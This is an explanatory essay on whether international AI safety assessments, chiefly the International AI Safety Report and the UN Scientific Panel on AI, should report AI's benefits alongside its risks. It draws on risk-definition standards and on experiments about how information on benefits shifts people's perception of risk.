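# Whether an assessment of AI safety should cover benefits as well as risks

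## The two international reports and what each was asked to cover

In a scientific assessment, a group of experts reviews the published research on a subject and tells governments what researchers know, where they disagree and what nobody has studied yet. The experts run no new experiments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change writes these assessments for the climate, and two international groups now write them for artificial intelligence.

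The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which has come out three times since May 2024, covers the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems, such as ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly told to assess "opportunities, risks and impacts". Its first publication, the Preliminary Report, appeared on 1 July 2026. Both groups write for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The two groups differ over how an assessment should treat evidence that AI benefits people.

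### Who commissioned the Safety Report and who writes it

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. The project's founding statement, the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), gave it a "narrowly defined scope" covering the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. The statement does not use the word "benefit". The experts would summarise existing work and make no policy recommendations. From the start, the government meant the report to complement work at the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

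It is also absent from the rules that followed three months later, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). These rules give the Chair the final say on the scope, the writers and the content, including the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel advises him by commenting on drafts. Each country at Bletchley could nominate a member, as could the UN, and the panel also includes nominees of the European Union and the OECD. If the Chair and a member cannot agree, the Chair decides, and the member may ask for the disagreement to be noted in a footnote or an appendix.

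Independent academics and researchers write the report, with more than 30 contributing to the 2026 edition. According to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither industry nor any government influenced the content of that year's edition. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The Crown owns the copyright, and Britain has committed to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

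Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited their evidence for the next one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both later editions, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. The United States had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2024 and 2025 editions but is not among the 29 countries on the 2026 list.

| Edition | Summit it was written for | Experts | Risks with a section of their own |
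| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim, May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | 13 |
| First full, January 2025 | Paris | 96 | 13 |
| Second full, February 2026 | India | over 100 | 8 |

Both full editions are organised around the same three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist for managing those risks. The chapter on capabilities comes closest to covering benefits, since a system that can write software or answer medical questions is plainly useful to somebody. But it measures performance, mostly on tests, and is not meant to measure what people gain.

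### What the three editions contain about benefits

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), set the pattern by focusing on risks. Its experts write that people will safely enjoy the technology's many potential benefits only if its risks are properly managed. They describe their job as identifying those risks and evaluating technical methods for addressing them, and they say they do not aim to "comprehensively assess all possible societal impacts" of general-purpose AI, "including its many potential benefits".

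The experts decline to survey the benefits of AI comprehensively, but in the conclusion they name education, medicine, research and higher productivity as the most promising prospects. Their scope does include one class of benefit, the use of general-purpose AI to reduce risks. They leave weighing benefits against harms to policymakers, who "must choose how to balance the opportunities and risks".

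Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, dissented from the interim edition. He found its general tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes. The interim edition records no dissent from any other member.

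The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), repeats the disclaimer almost word for word but adds a more positive passage before it. There the experts write that most uses of AI, most of the time, make people and organisations more effective, and that different types of AI carry different benefits and risks. In a note on results that arrived too late for the main text, Bengio remarks that policymakers will often have to weigh benefits against risks without much scientific evidence on either. The experts wrote that the scope of later editions was "not yet decided".

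A year later the scope had narrowed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition, states that "While this Report focuses on risks, general-purpose AI can also deliver significant benefits." Earlier editions had referred to "many potential benefits." The 2026 report adds that people are already putting these systems to good use in healthcare, research and education, though at very uneven rates around the world. It argues that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can erode trust and slow adoption, so anyone who wants the full benefits has a reason to manage the risks.

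The same edition covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their first reason is what they call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a useless measure, while one that waits may leave people exposed. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, and they think a careful review helps most there. Their second reason is that a narrower Safety Report complements assessments of AI's broader effects, such as the UN Panel's.

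A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics that were dropped. The separate sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research are also gone, while a new section covers risks to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools. All the topics the footnote lists are harms. The 2026 narrowing did not remove benefits from the Safety Report, because no edition had set out to review them.

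### What resolution 79/325 requires of the UN Panel

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, member states decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular political meeting to accompany it. They settled the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

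The Panel's main duty is to issue scientific assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of artificial intelligence. The Assembly did not define or rank these three terms, or prescribe a method for weighing them against one another. It also did not limit the Panel to general-purpose AI, so the remit covers a program that only reads X-rays as well as a chatbot.

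The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In practice, the members may describe a problem and governments' options for dealing with it, but they may not tell governments which to choose. Reporters pressed the Co-Chairs on this at the launch of the Preliminary Report, and the United Nations has published an automatic transcript of their answers. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make it less able to supply evidence. Maria Ressa, his fellow Co-Chair, said that leaving them out makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila alike.

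The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which handles policy. Governments, companies and civil society groups meet there for up to two days a year, and the Panel presents its annual report to them. The Assembly set up the Dialogue partly to promote AI's benefits, by helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets, and by helping to close the digital divides between and within countries. Its topics include safe and trustworthy AI systems and access to AI for developing countries.

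In the preamble, the Assembly limits the work of both the Panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". The Safety Report's experts had already chosen to leave military applications, such as lethal autonomous weapons, out of the 2024 and 2025 editions as a matter for other forums.

To manage conflicts of interest, the resolution requires every candidate to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect impartiality, and appointed members must keep their declarations up to date. It bars UN employees but not people who work for AI companies, and it allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. The Secretary-General draws up a list of 40 candidates after an open call, considering expertise and balance between regions and sexes, and the Assembly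 appoints them.

The Panel reports every year, may also publish briefs on particular themes, and updates the Assembly up to twice a year. Its members took up their posts in February 2026, and Ressa told reporters that they had written the Preliminary Report in about a month and a half. It came out days before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Mila, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session.

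### One scientist at the head of both

The resolution calls for two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio, of Canada, and Ressa, of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler. Bengio therefore works on both assessments. The Safety Report's rules let him decide its scope, but at the UN the Assembly has already set the scope, he shares the chair, and the text has to satisfy 40 people. Ressa described the Preliminary Report as the minimum on which all of them agree.

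Other people also link the two reports. The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists among the Panel's members Hoda Heidari, who was in the Safety Report's writing group for the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel for the same editions. The UN also nominates a member to that advisory panel. The two reports differ in scope because of how their mandates were set, not because they come from rival camps of scientists. The Safety Report's mandate came from a summit on safety, while the Panel's was negotiated by all UN member states, many of which were more worried about missing out on AI than about frontier AI.

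### The question

Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems able to write working software can also help create malware. A group of experts assessing AI's effect on computer security could handle the benefits in three ways. They could review only the evidence on malware and on safeguards against it, perhaps with a sentence acknowledging that programmers and defenders gain from AI. They could review the evidence on those gains too, and report it next to the evidence on attacks without weighing one against the other. Or they could weigh the two and decide whether the gains exceed the harms, which would require a common measure, or at least a judgement about whose losses count for how much.

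An assessment of AI safety could leave out the evidence on benefits, report it, or weigh it against the evidence on risks. All three editions of the Safety Report are risk-only assessments, which review evidence on harms and their prevention and at most mention benefits. A balanced assessment reviews evidence on both benefits and risks but need not weigh one against the other. Resolution 79/325 requires the UN Panel to produce at least a balanced assessment, and the Preliminary Report includes material on gains in science, education, healthcare and agriculture. The resolution contains no instruction on weighing benefits against risks, and a verdict that the gains justify the harms would be hard to reconcile with the Panel's duty not to prescribe.

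Neither body disputes that AI brings benefits or that governments should consider them when making policy. The Safety Report said in both 2024 and 2025 that balancing opportunities against risks is a policymaker's job. The two bodies disagree only about which evidence the experts should give policymakers to help them do it.

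## Risk, safety, benefit, opportunity and impact

Part of the disagreement over whether to cover benefits comes from vocabulary. "Risk" has two standard meanings, and an expert who picks one has partly decided what a report on AI risks should contain before reading any evidence. "Safety" complicates the choice because its usual definition depends on how much risk people will accept.

### Two meanings of risk

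Engineers usually define risk in terms of harm. Their common reference is *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft standards. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is anything that could cause it. For example, a wet floor is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people cross it, how likely they are to slip, whether they can grab a rail, and how badly a fall would hurt them.

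Writers on AI safety often follow Guide 51's definition of risk. Bengio uses nearly the same words in the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report, as does *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also applies the definition to AI, but first notes that economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability and that in finance it may mean uncertainty about returns. Risk in the financial sense includes possible gains, because an investment can return more than its owner expected.

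ISO has also published a definition of risk that covers good outcomes. *Risk management* (2018), the standard called ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to a note in the standard, an effect is a deviation from the expected, which can be positive, negative or both, and can create opportunities as well as threats. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads scans, hoping to shorten its waiting list. Under Guide 51 the risk is that the software misses a tumour, while ISO 31000 also counts the chance that the list shrinks faster than planned as a risk.

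A report on AI risks that skips the benefits leaves out very little under Guide 51's definition of risk, but about half of the subject under ISO 31000's broader one. The broader definition is familiar to people who work on safety. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces it, including the notes, in *Risk*, a glossary entry on safety management.

But ISO 31000 fits an international assessment badly. ISO wrote it for organisations, which set their own objectives and can therefore judge whether a deviation from them is good or bad. If a call centre replaces half its staff with chatbots, the firm gets closer to its objectives and the people it dismissed get further from theirs. A panel reporting to every government would first have to decide whose objectives count. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals are the closest to a shared list of objectives, but they are so broad that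 both the firm and its former staff could cite them in support of their position.

The broader definition also comes from documents about management. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) separates a risk assessment, which identifies, evaluates and reports risks, from the larger system of risk management, and notes that people often conflate the two. Managers have reason to track good surprises along with bad ones because they want their project to succeed, whereas people writing a scientific assessment have no project of their own. ISO may yet change its wording. It is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000, and the comment period on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's project page (ISS, *ISO/CD 31000*).

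The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses two definitions of risk in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. It takes from ISO 31000 the idea that the impacts of AI can be positive, negative or both. For negative impacts, it uses the engineers' formula, which combines the magnitude of a harm with its likelihood. NIST observes that risk management generally deals with negative impacts, but offers its framework as a way to reduce those and to "identify opportunities to maximize positive impacts".

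In practice, harms get most of the attention, and the chapter has a chart of potential harms but none of potential benefits. NIST advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system whose negative risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harms are already occurring, and it makes no exception for very useful systems. But it lets each organisation decide how much risk it will bear to achieve its objectives, and a system's usefulness could affect that decision. NIST is now revising the framework.

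### Safety and the risk people accept

Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". By this definition, a safe product still carries some risk, as all products do. ISO/IEC advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word as a guarantee.

Tolerable risk is the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC's list of factors that can determine it includes the demands a product has to meet, its suitability for its purpose and its cost effectiveness, which are partly questions about usefulness. People accept the risk of losing a finger to a chainsaw because it cuts down trees, but they would not accept the same risk from a toaster. So although Guide 51 leaves benefits out of its definition of risk, its definition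 of safety takes some of them into account.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 divides a risk assessment into risk analysis, in which experts identify hazards and estimate the risk, and risk evaluation, in which someone decides whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. Benefits matter mainly to the evaluation. The Safety Report's experts do the analysis and leave the evaluation to policymakers, so they do not set out to say whether AI is safe in Guide 51's sense.

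### Benefits, opportunities and impacts

A benefit is a gain that someone has shown to occur, while an opportunity is a gain that could occur if certain conditions are met. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and has saved thousands of them from preventable blindness. It also reports that a care network already existed to treat the patients the screening identified. The gain is a benefit for those patients, but in a country with the same software and no eye clinics, it is an opportunity that depends on having clinics.

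Opportunity and risk concern what may happen, while benefit and harm concern what has happened. Comparisons that mix the two are lopsided. Frauds that have emptied people's bank accounts look small next to a forecast of economic growth, and a successful screening programme looks small next to a possible catastrophe. A fair comparison would set past harms against past benefits, and risks against opportunities.

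An impact is an effect, good or bad. The UN Panel's mandate covers "opportunities, risks and impacts". Opportunities and risks are possible future effects, so only "impacts" can include what AI has already done. On this reading, proven benefits and proven harms both count as impacts.

### Mentioning, reporting and weighing

An assessment can merely mention benefits, report the evidence on them, or go as far as weighing them against the risks. Readers learn from a mention, like those in the Safety Report, that the gains exist, but not how large they are, who receives them or how sure anyone is of them.

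Reporting the evidence answers those questions and requires experts who can judge a classroom trial as well as a test of hacking ability. Weighing benefits against harms also requires a view on, say, how many hours of saved paperwork make up for one victim of fraud, which no trial can supply. NIST similarly says that analysis can reveal a trade-off between different measures of an AI system and show how large it is, but that how to resolve it depends on the values at play.

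The word "balanced" does not specify any of these degrees. The UN Panel uses it to mean evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". That rule covers how to handle evidence but not which evidence to collect, so a report that covered only harms could follow it.

An assessment can also cover some benefits in more depth than others. The Safety Report reviews the evidence on AI tools that reduce risks and only mentions other benefits. This is defensible if those other benefits have little to do with safety. Whether that is so depends on how each benefit relates to the harm in question.

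### How a benefit can bear on a safety question

Some benefits of AI reduce the same harms that AI causes. For example, AI can help a criminal write malware and help a bank detect it. The net risk is what remains after counting both effects. Even a strict reading of ISO/IEC Guide 51 allows for this kind of benefit, because the guide includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting a harm in the probability of that harm.

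Other benefits matter because people lose them when someone withholds or delays the technology. Guide 51 and ISO 31000 treat these forgone benefits differently. If a patient dies because a drug arrived late, Guide 51 does not count the death among the drug's risks, because the disease caused it. ISO 31000 can account for the death, since ISO's definition of an event includes something expected that does not happen. Guide 51 comes close where ISO/IEC warns drafters that a measure against one risk, such as a ban, should not create another intolerable risk.

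A benefit can also change how much risk people tolerate without changing the likelihood or severity of the harm. Patients accept side effects from chemotherapy that they would not accept from a headache pill. The benefit does not affect the estimate of the risk in such cases, but it may determine whether people accept the risk.

Finally, a benefit may be unrelated to the harm. For example, using a chatbot to plan a family holiday does not change how dangerous malware is.

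Which benefits are relevant depends on the decision a government faces. If it is considering a filter that blocks requests for malware, a family can still use the model to plan a holiday, so that benefit is irrelevant. If it is considering a ban on the whole model, the family would lose that use, and the benefit becomes a forgone one. The problem is worst for general-purpose AI, because one system has thousands of unconnected uses, while a program that only reads X-rays has one main use. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel recommends policies, so their experts cannot know which decision a reader has in mind and cannot settle in advance which benefits are relevant.

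### Five cases

| Case | Shown or possible? | Main bearing on safety | Does it resist sorting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity forecast | Possible | Unrelated to most particular harms | A little |
| Drug-discovery model | Shown for researchers, possible for patients | Patients lose treatments if someone withholds it | Partly |
| AI that finds software flaws | Shown | Reduces the same harm | Yes |
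| AI tutor | Shown, with either sign | Depends on whether poor learning counts as a harm | Yes |
| Reading aid for blind people | Mentioned by the UN Panel without evidence | All four | Yes |

A productivity forecast describes an opportunity. The forecasts that the UN Panel collected vary widely. Conservative ones put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) at under 1% over ten years, while others put gross domestic product 5–7% higher over the same period. These forecasts have no bearing on malware, but they do bear on harm to workers. In one scenario of full automation that the Panel cites, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from around 60% toward zero. The gain and the harm are then parts of the same event, and listing one under opportunities and the other under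 risks separates them.

AlphaFold, an AI model used in drug discovery, predicts the shapes of proteins. The Panel reports that it has predicted more than 200 million structures and that over 3 million researchers use them, which is good evidence that it benefits researchers. Patients benefit only when a drug passes its trials and reaches them, so for them AlphaFold is still largely an opportunity, which they would have lost if its makers had not shared it. For most drugs, benefit and opportunity are the only categories that apply. But if AlphaFold helped produce a vaccine against a pathogen that somebody engineered with AI, it would also reduce a harm that AI helped to cause.

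AI that finds software flaws can reduce the same harm it could cause, because developers can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But attackers can use the same list of flaws, so the benefit depends on who has it first and how quickly users install the fixes, neither of which is a property of the AI.

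An AI tutor can help students at first and harm their learning later. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved practice scores, but the students who had relied on it did worse on a later test. A version that gave guided hints reduced this harm. Of the five terms in this section's title, only "impact" covers both results.

Whether any of this concerns safety depends on the definition of harm. Under Guide 51, a student who learns less algebra has suffered no harm, so neither the tutor's gains nor its losses are safety matters. Other sources define harm more broadly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety engineers increasingly include some psychological harm, Bengio's examples of harm in 2025 include social disruption, and the 2026 Safety Report treats weaker critical thinking as a risk to human autonomy. If weaker thinking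 counts as a harm, a tutor that strengthens thinking reduces that harm. The more harms a risk-only assessment lists, the more benefits it will have to count as reductions in those harms.

The reading aid is the hardest of the five. The UN Panel only lists "improved assistive technologies" among the things AI can bring. ISO/IEC counts people who cannot access safety information among the consumers at greater risk of harm, so an aid that reads a medicine label aloud to a blind person can make that person safer. The aid can also cause the same harm by misreading the dose. Whether the user ends up safer depends on what would have happened without the aid. A neighbour might have read the label, or the user might have guessed. NIST calls for this kind of baseline wherever AI supports or replaces something people do, but acknowledges that it is difficult to establish because AI systems perform tasks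 differently from humans.

If a regulator withdraws a blind person's reading aid because it misreads medicine doses, the user also loses its help with letters, menus and novels, and the privacy of reading a bank statement without showing it to anyone. A blind person might well accept an aid that occasionally misreads a menu in exchange for that privacy, though perhaps not one that occasionally misreads a dose.

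## The case for reporting risks only

Someone can agree that taking away a blind person's reading aid does harm and still think that this harm belongs in a different document. Defenders of a risk-only assessment need not believe that the benefits of AI are small. They need only believe that scientists writing about safety should spend their pages elsewhere, and they can give four reasons:

- Readers and authors have limited attention, so pages on benefits dilute the warnings.
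- Benefits already have well-funded advocates, and risks do not.
- Scientists should estimate harms and leave governments to weigh them against other things.
- When governments ask for a report on safety, its authors should write one.

Each of the four reasons could justify reporting only risks by itself, so a critic has to answer all of them. Researchers have run experiments relevant to the dilution of warnings, but the other three reasons depend mostly on argument.

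### Limited attention

The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues runs to more than 150 pages before its references. About 50 pages describe eight risks, and about 50 more describe ways of managing them. A minister will probably read the three-page executive summary and perhaps a section that an adviser has marked. A long chapter on AI in medicine at the back of the report would not take up this minister's time, but a paragraph on medicine in the summary would displace one on something else, such as cyberattacks.

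Covering benefits also takes up places on the writing team and reviewers' time that could go to risks. A chair who recruits an expert to judge trials of AI tutors has one fewer place for an expert on malware, and the advisers and outside reviewers who read the sections on risks have to read the section on tutors as well.

But scarce attention is also a reason to leave out minor risks. The Safety Report's narrowing to frontier risks in 2026 fits this reasoning. Applied consistently, the argument favours a short report containing whatever would most help a government decide, and a page on how banks use AI to catch fraud might help more than another page on how criminals commit it. Scarce attention therefore supports a narrow scope, but not necessarily a risk-only one. To justify excluding all benefits, a defender also has to show that reading about them makes the dangers look smaller.

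### Experiments on benefits and perceived risk

There is good evidence for such an effect, and it long predates ChatGPT. Risk and benefit tend to go together in the real world, because societies ban things that are both dangerous and useless, but people tend to see them as opposites. Someone who thinks nuclear power is beneficial, for example, usually thinks it is fairly safe as well. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explained this with a mental short cut, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something partly by their general good or bad feeling about it.

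In the first of two experiments, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and alcohol. Some took as long as they liked, and the others had about five seconds for each rating. With unlimited time, the average correlation between the risk and benefit ratings for an item was −0.12, which is close to none. Under time pressure it was −0.37, and for alcoholic drinks it went from 0.07 to −0.71. The sample was small, but the result is a concern for a safety assessment that covers benefits, because its most important readers are in a hurry and may take high benefits as a sign of low risk.

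The second experiment tested the effect of information directly. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student was randomly assigned passages describing high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. A passage on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not mention benefits. Students who read only about high benefits likewise gave lower risk ratings afterwards for all three technologies, which should worry anyone planning a chapter on benefits.

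This was only a tendency. The passages shifted the rating they were aimed at in only half of 657 attempts. In those successful cases, the other rating moved as Finucane and colleagues had predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Still, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication in two larger studies, confirmed the strong negative link across three technologies, although people who read that a technology had few benefits did not go on to judge it riskier.

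The same pattern exists for AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 1,100 people in Germany, those who saw more risk in a use of AI saw less benefit in it. Perceived benefits also influenced how people felt about AI overall more than perceived risks did. A survey cannot show which judgement caused the other, but a defender of reporting only risks can reasonably worry that readers would give a chapter on benefits more weight than one on risks.

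However, the Oregon passages read more like advertisements than scientific assessments. The passage on the benefits of nuclear power promised almost unlimited electricity. A scientific panel would also report that some benefits are uncertain and that others have reached only a few people, so its text would presumably do less to make the dangers look small.

### Experiments on messages about AI

A change in perceived risk matters to a government assessment mainly if it changes what people want done, and experiments on AI provide less evidence of that second change. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, asked 491 people, most of them recruited through a Chinese research platform, to read about a chatbot that answers health questions. One version stressed convenience, and the other stressed wrong answers and missed warning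 signs. The emphasis had a large effect on perceived risk, accounting for about a fifth of the variation that the rest of the design left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.195). On average, it had no effect on people's attitude to using the chatbot or their intention to use it. The experiment did not test a text that covered both benefits and risks.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans good news, bad news or no news about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the good news made people about 21 points more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, and the bad news made them about 29 points more pessimistic. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It was about 42 among people who read no news, 5.4 points higher after bad news,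 and 4.2 points lower after good news. The abstract reports that good news lowered support for regulation, but the drop missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). If this holds for other kinds of safeguard, a chapter on benefits could make readers much more optimistic while barely reducing their support for regulation.

One experiment comes closer than these to a balanced report, because some participants read both sides. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read one saying it could bring dangers and even end humanity, some read both, and some read neither.

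| What people read | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
| --- | --- |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| The hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| The warning | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |

Only the difference between the hopeful sentence and the warning was statistically significant, and it was small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. Adding the hopeful sentence to the warning raised support for AI by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against dilution, because a single sentence is a weak form of either message, and because Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, including funding and a possible ban, rather than how dangerous people thought it was.

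The largest study tests a different kind of distraction. Critics often complain that talk about human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

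Concern about present harms did not fall as concern about catastrophe rose. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines even raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. There was a hint of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this difference was on the edge of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

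So people do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry that a second topic uses up. But if people judge by a general feeling, a second warning pushes that feeling in the same direction as the first, so there is no reason to expect it to distract them, while evidence of benefits pushes the feeling the other way. Hoes and Gilardi's result therefore does not rule out that covering benefits would dilute the warnings about risks, as defenders of a risk-only scope fear.

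All these participants were students or members of the public, and none read more than a few short texts. The Safety Report's readers include officials who have advisers and may spend a week on the subject. A more direct test would give two groups of officials the same chapter on cyberattacks, add a chapter on AI in medicine for one group, and ask both how serious the threat is and which measures they would support. The existing evidence shows that one-sided praise of a technology can make it seem safer, but not that a careful account of benefits would make governments less willing to act.

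### Who speaks for the benefits

Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to describe its benefits, and governments hoping for growth often describe them too. In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, for example, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes that AI is transforming economies, revitalising public services and speeding up science. He hopes that a shared understanding of the technology will help people adopt it. His government commissioned the report, and readers see this praise before they reach the first risk.

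The argument is stronger when it rests on what governments can change, and not only on who promotes their views most. A company will build a profitable assistant for doctors whether or not a panel of scientists describes its advantages. There is much less money in working out how a model might help a novice make a pathogen, or how to prevent that. If a scientific panel has limited influence, it may do more good by concentrating on problems that the market does less to solve.

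In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a related reason for talking mostly about risks. He worried, among other things, that the head of an AI company who dwells on AI's benefits can sound like a propagandist. He devoted the essay to the benefits anyway. Its sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wrote it to jar people and provoke a public debate. Both essays define "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, so they discuss the benefits and dangers of the same kind of system.

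Amodei worries about praising AI because he sells it, which gives listeners grounds to discount what he says. Bengio's experts do not speak for a company, so readers have less reason to discount their statement that a tool helps radiologists. Anyone who distrusts company claims about benefits, which are often hard to check, should want independent scientists to examine them. The advocates' financial interest is a reason for an assessment to cover benefits sceptically, but only a weak reason to leave them out.

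Companies mainly promote the benefits that customers will pay for. A service that advises smallholders on crop disease in a language with few speakers may do a great deal of good and have nobody to promote it. The premise that benefits already have advocates is therefore true of office software but doubtful for many of the gains that poorer countries hope for. A panel that leaves out all benefits also leaves out those that lack advocates.

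Claims about AI's risks also have influential backers. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics, as Hoes and Gilardi note, think such warnings suit technology companies. Saying that a product could end humanity does make it sound impressive. If the critics are right, a panel cannot tell advertising from evidence by whether a claim is about benefits or risks.

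### Estimating harm and weighing it

ISO/IEC Guide 51 separates the analysis of a risk from the decision about whether to tolerate it, and that decision depends on values. Scientists who make that decision also risk losing people's trust in their estimates. For example, if computer scientists announce how many defrauded pensioners would be acceptable in exchange for better translation software, people who disagree may stop trusting their figures on fraud too.

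Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication, made a similar point about the pandemic in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026). He said that telling people to follow the science does not work, because policy mixes scientific evidence with the values and preferences of each region.

This is the most persuasive of the four premises, but it does not lead to a risk-only report. It separates estimating from deciding, and benefits can be estimated too. How many weeks a scan-reading program takes off a hospital's waiting list is as much a matter of fact as how many tumours it misses, and a health minister needs to know both. Under this premise, scientists can report both numbers but should not say whether the shorter list is worth the missed tumours.

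A defender can answer that harms are easier to report without taking sides. Almost everybody agrees that a missed tumour is bad, but people disagree about whether it is good for students to write essays faster. This difference would justify more caution about benefits if the Safety Report dealt only with deaths, injuries and theft. But the 2026 edition also covers the labour market and human autonomy, where people disagree about the harms too. For example, a busy shopkeeper may find it convenient to have a machine do arithmetic, while someone who dislikes relying on machines may see this as a loss of autonomy.

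A defender can also say that governments will get their estimates of benefits from somewhere else. This makes the argument valid, but it adds the premise that some other body estimates benefits as carefully as the Safety Report estimates risks. That body is mainly the UN Panel, so the defence of the Safety Report's scope depends partly on how well the UN Panel does its job. If no other body does the job well, ministers will be weighing thoroughly researched risks against promotional claims about benefits. They could then be too cautious if they dismiss those claims, or not cautious enough if they believe them.

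### Keeping to the mandate

If Bengio turned the Safety Report into a survey of AI and economic growth, the governments that backed it at Bletchley Park could reasonably object that they had agreed to something else.

A fixed scope also protects the Chair from pressure. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition. A company that wants a friendlier report cannot easily ask for a chapter on the benefits of its products when the report is known to cover only risks. Otherwise, Bengio would have to decide which benefits to include while the companies that profit from them commented on his choice.

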